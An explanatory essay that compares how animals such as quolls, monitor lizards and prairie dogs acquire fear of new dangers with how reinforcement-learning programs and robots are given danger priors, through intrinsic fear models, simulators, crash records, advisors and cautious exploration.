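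Conservationists can use live toads to teach yellow-spotted monitors to avoid eating toxic toads. In *Teacher toads* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues tested releasing young toads ahead of the invasion. Scientific American reports that monitor populations with these "teacher toads" often survived the arrival of adult toads, while monitors virtually disappeared from places without them. In an earlier trial, one or two small toads were enough to teach a monitor, according to BusinessWorld's *Australian giant monitor lizards trained to avoid eating toxic toads*. Once toads breed in an area, their young may teach the same lesson without human help.

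### Quolls that evolved to avoid toads

A few quoll populations in Queensland have survived alongside toads for at least 70 years. Kelly and Phillips (2017), in *Get smart*, found that these quolls investigated toads only briefly and did not attack them. Quolls from areas without toads varied in their responses, and many attacked.

To test whether the avoidance was inherited, Kelly and Phillips bred quolls from both kinds of population and raised the young in identical conditions (*Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*, 2019). They offered 107 young quolls a toad's leg, which is not deadly. About a third of those with Queensland parents ate it, compared with 60 per cent of those with Northern Territory parents (University of Melbourne, 2018). Young with one parent from each population were about as reluctant as pure Queensland quolls, so the trait may be dominant,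 meaning that one copy of the relevant gene is enough.

Some quolls were already reluctant to eat toads, so selection did not require a new mutation. But if attacking a toad is nearly always fatal, it is surprising that a third of the Queensland young still ate the toad leg after up to 80 generations of selection. A severed leg may lack the cues that make these quolls avoid a live toad. Refusing the leg may also not guarantee survival, because 40 per cent of the Northern Territory young refused it, yet toads wiped out most populations there.

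In 2017 the researchers released 54 quolls, some of them hybrids with Queensland ancestry, on an island with toads. They had trained every released animal to avoid toads, but not the young born later. A year later the population had fallen substantially, for reasons the researchers could not determine, but some young quolls were living alongside the toads. Phillips argues that an inherited aversion could solve the problem permanently, whereas training needs repeating.

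### What separates recovery from collapse

Prey recover more easily when a new danger resembles an old one. Mainland quolls avoid the smell of cats, which reached Australia only with European settlers, perhaps because cats share a chemical cue with older predators. Wallabies that learned to fear a model fox also became wary of a cat but not of a goat. Berger (2007) accordingly warns in *Carnivore repatriation and holarctic prey* that the recovery of moose and elk may not predict how prey respond to predators from elsewhere. Quolls have even more trouble recognising cane toads as dangerous, because the toads resemble food.

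An aversion can also extend to harmless animals that resemble the dangerous one. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, found that Australian rainbowfish living with cane toads avoided toad tadpoles but also attacked fewer native tadpoles. The fish missed some safe meals, which is a small loss compared with being poisoned.

Animals without a useful inherited response to a danger need to learn from encounters they can survive. Young toads and treated baits give predators such encounters. For prey, *Taking the bait* notes that low levels of exposure to invasive predators, such as cats, may quickly produce defences that help animals survive after release. People have to limit the number of cats, because too many would kill the animals before they learned.

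Animals can learn about danger more safely from companions. In 2007 Debra Shier and Donald Owings reported an experiment that exposed young captive prairie dogs to predators under controlled conditions, some with experienced adults and some without. Those trained with adults were more likely to be alive a year after release. Tammar wallabies also become wary of a model fox after watching another wallaby react fearfully to it. Quolls and monitors live mostly alone, so they have much less chance to learn about toads this way.

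## Artificial learners with evolved or built-in fear

A monitor lizard can learn to avoid toads by eating one too small to kill it. A robot that learns by trial and error needs similar protection, because it could wreck itself or injure someone before it has learned anything. Many such robots use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number, based on how good or bad the outcome is.

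### Simulated prey that evolved fear

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let simulated natural selection shape the reward function. In the February 2026 version of their simulation, up to 450 prey and 50 predators move around a walled square. Prey eat food pellets and predators eat prey. An animal dies if it runs out of energy, and one with plenty of energy can reproduce without a mate.

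Every newborn starts with an untrained neural network, so it has to learn how to move, feed and escape during its own life. It inherits only four numbers, which set how rewarding it finds eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. For example, the reward a prey animal gets from seeing a predator is

*0.1 × predator weight × closeness of the nearest predator*

where closeness runs from 0 to 1. If the inherited weight is −20, the animal loses 1 unit of reward at each step when closeness is 0.5, and 2 units when it touches the predator. It can therefore learn to turn away before a predator has ever caught it. The inborn alarm in Byrnes's account of the brain trains later fears in a similar way.

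All the weights began close to zero and changed through random mutation. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 473 to 501 generations of prey. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which amounts to fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight, so they found the sight of a predator rewarding. Prey in those two runs also evolved a strong attraction to each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual escape less necessary.

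The two strategies competed within one of the fearful runs. About halfway through, the prey split into two lineages. One formed larger groups and was mostly attracted to predators, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. The fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the social one, but fearful and fearless prey coexisted in every run.

Kanagawa and Doya also changed the conditions.

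| Change | Prey's response to the danger | Prey's response to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with wider mouths | Stronger fear | Stronger attraction |
| 20 per cent more food | Most were attracted to predators | Less avoidance |
| 20 per cent less food | Little change | More avoidance |
| Fixed pits instead of predators | Attraction to pits in every run | Avoidance in every run |

Less food may have had little effect on fear because it also reduced the average number of predators from 23 to 18. The result for extra food is less certain because populations died out so often that Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs, and the surviving populations may not be typical.

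Food collected around the pits, which may explain why the animals were attracted to them. An animal lost 10 units of energy when it fell in, and some survived three or four falls. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting plays an important part in the evolution of fear. However, the pits were also less deadly than the predators and had more food nearby, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of movement. Real animals also avoid drops, which do not move. A fairer test would use deadly pits and spread the food evenly around the square.

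The prey's fear came from the deaths of earlier generations, as it does in nature. Each run had about 350 prey alive at a time and lasted nearly 500 generations, so it probably involved more than 100,000 prey deaths, although many were from hunger or old age.

### A separate system for fear

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built fear into a learner instead of waiting for it to evolve. Their program has two parts. The ordinary learner estimates the long-term value *Q* of each action, adding rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much punishment, *V*, to expect in each place, and it favours actions that withdraw from harm. A weight *ω* between 0 and 1 sets the influence of fear:

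*strength of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) · Q + ω · V*

*strength of any other action = (1 − ω) · Q*

The program usually picks the stronger action. Suppose approaching something has a value of 0.5, withdrawing a value of 0.2, and the expected punishment is 0.6. With *ω* at 0.1, approach has a strength of 0.45 and withdrawal 0.24, so the program will probably approach. With *ω* at 0.5, approach falls to 0.25 and withdrawal rises to 0.40.

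Fear is most useful early on, when the ordinary learner has little experience and its values are unreliable. Once it can predict the results of its actions, those values already include the punishments. The fear system then counts the punishments a second time and ignores any reward that lies beyond them. Mahajan and colleagues therefore let the weight fall as uncertainty falls:

*ω = min(κΩ, 1)*

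Here *Ω* is a running average of the size of the learner's prediction errors, and *κ* is a scaling factor. In the main simulation *κ* was 6.5, so an average error of 0.1 would give fear a weight of 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 would give it a weight of 0.13.

In that simulation, the program had to cross a maze to earn 1 unit of reward, and it lost 0.1 on each painful square. One move in ten slipped sideways. Over 1,000 trips, raising a fixed *ω* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the program did badly on both measures, because it no longer moved steadily toward the goal and each trip lasted until it got there. With a flexible weight, total pain was almost as low as at 0.5, and the program took far fewer steps. The weight settled at 0.42 because the slips kept some outcomes unpredictable.

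A fixed fear could also keep the program from discovering a better option. In a T-shaped maze, one arm held a reward of 0.1 and the other held a reward of 1 behind a painful stretch with a penalty of at least 0.5. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the program learned less about the value of the larger reward, just as a fox that stops digging never finds out that its area is good.

The comparison somewhat favours the flexible weight, because the researchers tuned its settings for each maze. They claim only that suitable settings exist. The program's expected punishments and average error both start at zero, so it has no fear until it meets a punishment or an unexpected outcome. Its only prior knowledge is which actions count as withdrawal. The researchers supplied this by first training it in the same maze with punishments and no rewards, as a stand-in for evolution.

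The program learned the rest from its own pain, which did no lasting damage in the main maze. In another simulation, a moving predator could kill the program, but a new trip began after each death, so it could die repeatedly while it learned.

### Looking for flexible fear in people

Mahajan and colleagues also tested 28 people in virtual reality. Each person saw jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. For two colours, the correct choice led to a painful shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong choice 80 per cent of the time. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the person did. Halfway through, the person's choice began to affect the chance of a shock for those colours too.

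Over 240 trials, a person who always chose correctly would have received about 66 shocks, and one who guessed would have received about 120. Participants received 89 on average, so they had learned a good deal.

The support for flexible fear comes from comparing models of people's choices. On a scale where lower scores mean better predictions, a model without the fear system scored 7,960, one with fixed fear scored 7,948 and one with flexible fear scored 7,864. Direct measures of people's behaviour did not show flexible fear. Their tendency to withdraw was not quite statistically significant in the first half, and it did not fall significantly as the shocks became easier to control.

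All three models allowed for a general preference for one action, and most people preferred to approach. The shocks only ever became more controllable, so practice or boredom could have produced a similar change over time. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

### Intrinsic fear

A learner can forget a danger because it has become good at avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-term value of each action. Such a network trains on a store of past experiences. As it avoids catastrophes, they make up a shrinking share of that store, until there are too few examples for the network to remember them. It then drifts back towards the same mistake.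 A large penalty does not prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability *F* that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few situations before it into a permanent danger store and earlier ones into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps training on dangerous situations even when they become rare.

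The program then subtracts the predicted danger from its learning target, the number towards which it adjusts its estimate of an action's value:

*y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)*

In this formula, *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *max Q* is the estimated value of the best action *a′* available there. The fear factor *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With *λ* at 40, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe subtracts 4 units.

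The researchers used that setting in a simple game about climbing a hill. The program earned more the higher it was, up to 1 unit per step, but it died if it went over the edge. An ordinary network learned to stay on the hill but later began walking off it again. Every network with a fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts.

Results also depended on how far ahead the fear model predicted failure. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some fear models detected the danger only five moves before a failure, which was too late to recover. A range of 20 moves worked better, particularly when the predicted danger rose gradually.

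They also tested three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model increased the score and reduced the number of deaths. In *Seaquest*, it increased the score but left the death rate about the same. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary network scored nothing in the available time, while the one with a fear model learned to cross.

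Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate fear model reduces average reward only slightly if the best strategy rarely needs to enter danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most *λε*, where *ε* is the probability that the best strategy is in the danger zone. With *λ* at 40 and *ε* at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. The guarantee is much weaker if the best strategy often passes close to danger, as a driver does in traffic.

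The program learned about danger only from its own catastrophes, so intrinsic fear can stop a learner from repeating a fatal mistake but cannot prevent the first one. The program needed at most 14 deaths per network on the hill, but training in *Freeway* took a few thousand games.

### Fear that stops a learner from learning

Later researchers found that early penalties can make a program too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a program to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After early penalties for falling in, it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It had learned to expect low rewards everywhere, not just near the water.

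Mani and colleagues therefore trained a danger model to predict how many steps away the nearest unsafe state was likely to be, and gave this prediction to the program as an extra input instead of subtracting a fear penalty. The program could then learn when a risk was worth taking. In one task, a simulated robot hand learned to turn a pen. With one standard training method, it dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training, and adding the danger model reduced this to about 4,800. The hand also performed better by the end, but it still needed thousands of failures to learn.

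The researchers also moved a danger model from a simulated button-pressing task to a target-reaching task. A program that used the old model unchanged learned faster than one without a danger model, but a danger model trained from scratch on the new task gave better final results because the dangers were distributed differently. When the old model could keep learning, the program's final results were about as good as with the model trained from scratch, and it met the safety limit sooner.

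An inherited fear that never changes can be much worse. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a program that used a safety prior from earlier tasks, stayed in a small safe region and never completed the new tasks. A method that explored more could reach the goals but also entered unsafe states more often. Driving programs show a similar trade-off. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fear-inspired program usually completed a left turn without a protecting signal but drove slowly.

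### Learning fear from examples

A program can also learn about a danger from examples instead of its own deaths, as monkeys do when they watch a frightened companion. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated street. The program had to reach a goal along the pavement, and the game ended without penalty if it stepped into the road. The researchers trained a fear model on 38 short sequences that approached the road and 38 that did not. The program then lost reward whenever its recent movements resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

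| Fear model | Average length of a game, out of 150 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| Trained on single images | 61 |
| Trained on sequences, easily triggered | 129 |
| Trained on sequences, moderately sensitive | 135 |
| Trained on sequences, hard to trigger | 108 |

Because the program almost never reached the goal, a longer game usually meant a later death. The model trained on single images is an example of how a badly designed fear can make dying more attractive. It produced a small penalty at nearly every step, so the program could reduce its total penalty by ending the game early.

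The easily triggered and moderately sensitive models kept the program alive longer, but every version performed poorly at the task, with an average reward close to zero, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good strategy. The researchers supplied the dangerous examples, so the program did not have to die to train the fear model, but it still died during its 1,000 training games.

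### Dangers learned in simulators

Engineers can let a robot fail in a simulator, then use what it learned there on a real machine. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot that learns household tasks from a single video of a person. They trained a separate danger model for each type of failure, such as hitting something, pressing too hard or losing its grip. Before moving, the robot considers several actions similar to the one in the video. It rates each by its most likely type of failure, then chooses the one with the lowest risk. If every option looks dangerous, it returns to an earlier position and tries something else.

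The danger models learned from simulated failures rather than real accidents, and they worked on the real robot without retraining in seven tasks, including loading an oven and wiping a whiteboard. One reason is that they used three-dimensional maps of points, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Another is that types of failure such as collisions recur across many tasks.

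*SafeMimic* avoids dangerous actions at the last moment, but a simulator can also shape the robot's behaviour from the start. *OopsieVerse* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks damage to objects. Researchers tested a real robot arm on shelving a cereal box and pouring water. It behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 trials after training that accounted for damage, compared with 15 of 20 after training that ignored it. It completed about as many tasks either way. The difference in safety is large but comes from only two tasks.

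Some systems also need a little real data. The robot in *SafeLoop* (2026) goes back to a safe position when it predicts a hazard, then tries again. Its developers used only simulation to train the part that decides when to go back, but they used labelled real-world photographs to adjust the part that recognises risk. Across three tasks with 25 attempts each, hazards fell by about 78 per cent and the success rate stayed about the same.

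People can also write fear directly into the reward function. In *SLAC* (2025), a robot training in simulation loses reward for large or sudden movements, collisions and excessive force. The same penalties worked for every task tested. The penalty weights play the same role as the weights Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherited, but they came from engineers' knowledge of what damages a robot. No robot had to be damaged to produce the penalties, though the robot still had to learn in simulation how to avoid them.

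A real robot can still fail to avoid a danger that the simulator represents badly. *SPiDR* (2025) deals with this by measuring where the simulator's predictions are uncertain and penalising the robot for going there. Like neophobia, this makes the robot avoid some harmless situations, but it doesn't require an example of the particular accident to be avoided.

### Learning from recorded accidents

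Accident records can include dangers that a simulator's designers did not think of. Self-driving cars train mostly on journeys without accidents, so they have few examples of what happens just before a crash. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took such examples from real crash reports, rewrote them from the driver's point of view and stored them alongside records of ordinary driving. When the system considers an action, it looks up similar cases and checks how they ended.

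On a benchmark of recorded driving scenes, this raised the share of preferred actions that the system recognised from 24 to 53 per cent. Choosing well in recorded scenes does not prove that a car would crash less often. The system's knowledge came from accidents that other drivers had already had, so the car did not need to crash to learn from them.

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses similar records to simulate dangerous situations for testing self-driving cars. Its model learns from a small number of human crashes and much more data on normal driving. It can generate particular types of risk on demand, so engineers can see how a car's software handles them before the car encounters them on the road.

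## Whether the animal case supports giving artificial learners a danger prior

Engineers can build a fear of danger into a program, and in several experiments this made the program safer. Whether the history of animals gives designers a reason to do so is a separate question. The argument from animals has four premises:

1. Where some mistakes are irreversible, no learner does well in every possible world without prior knowledge or help.
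2. Animals survive in such a world because the deaths of earlier generations supplied that knowledge.
3. Designers can supply it in another way.
4. What they supply would cover the dangers that matter.

The claim about irreversible mistakes is a matter of mathematics and is close to certain. The claim about coverage is the weakest.

### Two buttons and no clue

Suppose a machine has two buttons. In one world, button A gives 1 unit of reward per press, and button B is a trap that permanently ends all reward. In another world the buttons are swapped, and the machine has no information about which world it is in. Kosoy (2019) uses a similar example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show that no algorithm can learn the right behaviour in both worlds.

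Let *p* be the probability that the machine presses A first. It fails with probability *p* if A is the trap and 1 − *p* if B is. These add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. Intelligence doesn't help, because the machine has no evidence before its first press. Refusing to press doesn't help either, since it earns as little as the trap does. If the machine faced ten such pairs in a row, then for any policy, some arrangement of the traps would leave it at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

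Prior knowledge makes failure less likely but does not remove the worst case. If A is the trap in 90 per cent of the worlds the machine might encounter, a machine that presses B will fail only in the other 10 per cent, but it will always fail in those.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the learner after each attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid it, which is to judge a learner only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, a machine in a trap performs perfectly, because no action would earn it more reward.

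### Curiosity that ends in destruction

A learner meets the forgiving standard of *asymptotic optimality* if, in every world whose workings a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such a learner will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

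The proof begins by showing that the learner must keep trying every action. Suppose it has jumped off a roof five times and decides to stop. Some computable world matches everything it has seen, except that the sixth jump would bring the highest possible reward forever. A learner that must do well in every computable world cannot ignore this one, so it jumps again. The same reasoning applies after every later jump. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

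The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to earn almost the highest possible reward forever, since a learner that found one could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that every asymptotically optimal learner designed so far has the same problem even without that assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the learner's end would come.

A learner with a prior can escape the risk by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, an agent can take a certain reward of half a unit at each step or try a button that may start giving a full unit at some unknown time. The agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that the button will never give anything. One try at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of about 0.59 compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never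 give anything rises to about 99 per cent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent leaves the button alone, though it may be missing a larger reward.

### What surviving animals can and cannot show

The breeding experiments with flies and quolls showed that natural selection can give animals knowledge of danger, but it is less certain that this knowledge explains why animals have survived.

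Biologists can study the behaviour only of lineages that survived. Suppose a new predator threatens 1,000 species with equally good danger priors, and 100 survive because they happen to live in places that are hard to reach. The priors do not explain which species survived, because the 900 that died out had them too. But a biologist who could study only the survivors would find danger priors in every species and might conclude that the priors saved them. This mistake is called *survivorship bias*, and it is a serious risk here because, by the usual estimate, more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived have died out.

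Selection also involves losses that few designers could accept. If a pair of rats has 60 young and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the young live to breed. The other 58 may all have had sound danger priors. A designer with one spacecraft, or a hospital with one surgical robot, cannot tolerate such losses. Selection also fails to act on small risks, such as a danger that kills one animal in 50,000 per generation. In a fleet of a million cars, a danger of that size would cause 20 deaths.

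Animals have protection besides what they inherit. Children who have just started walking often misjudge drops, and most survive because adults watch them. Cohen and colleagues describe childhood as a period when parents try to make the surroundings safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that earlier deaths supplied part of the knowledge animals need, in species that could lose those individuals without dying out.

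### Other places to get a prior

Designers do not have to wait for their machines to die. The table compares their options with natural selection.

| Source of the prior | Who suffers the harm | What the prior is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Earlier generations | New dangers, and those that leave no survivors |
| Simulated deaths | Nobody | Dangers that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
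| Accident records | People in past accidents | Accidents that have not happened yet or that nobody recorded |
| Designers' rules | Nobody new | Dangers that designers do not foresee or cannot define |
| A teacher | Nobody, if the teacher acts safely | Dangers that the teacher does not know how to avoid |

A large advantage of simulation over natural selection is that engineers can learn from total failure. If a danger kills every member of a species, no animals are left to inherit a fear of it, but an engineer whose simulated robots are all destroyed still has a record of how it happened. Designers can also write rules against events that have never happened, which selection cannot do.

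Kosoy points out that for any task people can do, someone already has the prior knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Much of what people know is intuitive and hard to write as formal rules, which is a reason to let the machine consult a person while it learns.

### Learning with an advisor

In Kosoy's method, *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner can hand any move to an advisor, who makes it while the learner watches. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor's habits. It then works as follows:

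1. At the start of each stretch of time, it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each move, it checks whether the advisor might make the same move according to every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, it goes ahead. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities as it goes and discards any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely.

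The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. The advisor must also have at least a small chance of making the best move in any situation, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The advisor does not have to be skilled. In a world without traps, an advisor who moved at random would be enough, and the learner could become far better than its advisor.

The proof sets an upper limit on the learner's *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learner earned. Let *H* be roughly the number of moves ahead the learner takes into account. Total regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4), and the likely number of delegations no faster than *H*^(1/4). If *H* becomes 16 times as large, the limit on regret per move halves and the limit on delegations doubles, so the learner needs help on a shrinking share of its moves. But doubling the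 number of hypotheses roughly triples both limits, and a realistic list would be enormous.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The learner in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) does not need a list of possible worlds. It can ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. The paper first proves that, in the worst case, a learner that asks on only a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

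The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. Learning the right action in one section doesn't help the learner in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, but the learner can ask only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which makes roughly 450,000 wrong moves. Even if each wrong move has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

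Asking for help works if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and the learner can apply what it is told to similar situations, with a risk that grows no faster than the difference between them. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but it asks for help when the situation is too different from every one in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of rounds grows, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help both approach zero.

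In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to worlds in which actions affect what happens next and the learner must earn rewards as well as stay safe. Nobody resets the learner, and it may never see the same situation twice. Over *T* rounds, leaving out smaller factors, both the number of questions and the regret compared with the mentor grow no faster than

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. With one measurement, the limit on regret per round halves whenever *T* becomes 16 times as large. With ten, *T* must become about 4 million times as large. A street or an operating theatre would need far more than ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues say that it is not ready for practical use. Their result shows that safe learning with a teacher is possible in principle,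 but not that it is affordable.

A small experiment by Cohen and colleagues is more encouraging. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its moves and earned more reward than its mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, and it could still fall into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

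### How this differs from monkeys learning fear

The monkeys that came to fear snakes by watching videotapes also learned about danger without being hurt, but they could not ask questions. A wild monkey learns about a danger only if it happens to be watching when a companion shows fear. The learners in these proofs can request help just before they need it, and the mentor shows them what to do rather than just what to avoid, as a frightened companion would.

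Watching a companion's terror of flowers did not make the monkeys afraid of flowers. This selectivity protects a monkey from copying a companion's mistaken fear, but it could also stop the monkey from learning about a flower that really was dangerous. The learners in the proofs are not selective in this way. A mentor with a dangerous habit would pass it on to them, which is why Kosoy must assume that the advisor never enters a trap. A designer who expected unreliable teachers might combine the two approaches by making the learner require more evidence for some lessons than for others.

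### Coverage and excess caution

A danger prior covers only the dangers that were present in its source. Australian predators had inherited plenty of caution, but little of it helped when cane toads first arrived. The gap may be worse for artificial learners, because people often build them to do things nobody has done before.

A teacher can guard against some dangers that no one has identified. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. The same person might not recognise the danger if a machine began the sequence. A teacher who chooses the actions protects better against such dangers than one who only vetoes bad ones.

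Designers could also give the learner something like the neophobia of rats, making it wary of anything unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner with no teacher that can either act or do nothing. Acting earns at most 1 unit but can lose any amount, while doing nothing earns zero and teaches the learner nothing. The learner knows one kind of situation in which acting is beneficial, and the possible losses grow only gradually with distance from that situation. It acts only within a trusted region around that situation, and it stops acting in any part of the region that proves harmful. The region's radius grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, so a learner with a million rounds ahead of it has a trusted region only twice as wide as that of a learner with a thousand.

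They prove that some caution of this kind is necessary, because a learner that always acts on the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. But they also prove that when every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can be sure of doing well, and the safest policy is to do nothing forever. This caution also helps only if doing nothing is safe, and it isn't for a mouse under a hawk or a car in the fast lane.

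In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution. Their learners chose between two levers that gave a reward of 1 unit with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also carried a small chance of a 1,000-unit loss. Some learners used Bayes' rule with a fixed prior probability that the world was risky. Another assigned no probability to that risk and judged each lever by the worst case.

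| True share of risky worlds | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Assumed the worst | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Assumed the worst | 0% | 39.6 |

A badly wrong prior made catastrophe 16 times as common. A pessimistic learner, which assumed the worst, avoided that, but in the mostly safe worlds it lost as much as if it had chosen the poorer lever 99 times. The trusting learner's 1.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units in those worlds is an average loss of 15 units per run, so it still did better on average than the pessimist. If a catastrophe had meant losing more than about 2,600 units and nothing else had changed, the pessimist would have done better. The pessimist could guard against the trap only because the researchers had included trapped levers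 among its hypotheses.

Caution sometimes makes an agent only slightly less helpful. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents based on 12 language models to quit a task when their confidence was low. The agents' safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03. The tests used simulated tools. Quitting also helps only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty and safely leave the task unfinished.

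### Design features that the animal evidence supports

Animal evidence is more useful as a guide to how a danger prior might work than as proof that one would be enough.

| Design feature | Best evidence from animals | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cues that work from the start | Mice under a looming disc, and newborn goats at a visible drop | Strong |
| Learning that depends on the kind of harm | Rats that link taste with illness and light with shock | Strong, but from few laboratories |
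| Small first samples | Rats that nibbled poisoned bait, and monitors that met small toads | Moderate |
| Learning from others | Monkeys that watched frightened companions, and prairie dogs trained with adults | Strong in social species |
| Caution that the learner can revise | Fears that fade after harmless encounters | Mixed |

Innate fears of simple cues protect an animal before it has learned anything, and a new robot needs the same protection. But animals may rely on crude cues only because genes cannot specify better ones. An engineer can train a danger detector on thousands of examples before the robot first moves, so having the detector in place from the start matters more than keeping its cues simple.

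Harm-specific learning helps an animal find the cause of an injury quickly. Similarly, a robot that dropped a glass could consider its grip as a possible cause before the colour of the wallpaper. The bias has to suit the harms the learner will meet. Otherwise the learner will attribute a harm to the wrong cause, as cancer patients do when they develop an aversion to food after chemotherapy makes them nauseous.

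Taking a small sample first works only if a small sample does less harm than a large one. This is true of most poisons but not of cliffs. Liaw and Plaut rely on a similar condition when they assume that losses grow gradually. The proofs about mentors leave out this kind of learning. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning, and suggest studying how a learner without a mentor could do the same.

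Learning from others has the best support outside biology, because the proofs show that a learner with a suitable teacher can avoid traps and gradually stop needing help. The animal evidence on revisable caution is partly a warning, because animals can keep avoiding something after the danger has passed, and the avoidance can keep them from learning that it is now safe. The case for letting a machine revise its fears rests more on simulations than on animals. In those simulations, programs with flexible fear did better than programs with strong, fixed fear.

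Letting a machine revise its danger prior is also risky if it relies only on its own accident-free record. If a delivery robot has crossed a junction 1,000 times without a crash, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 3 in 1,000 per crossing. But at 50 crossings a day, a risk just under that limit would still mean about one crash a week.
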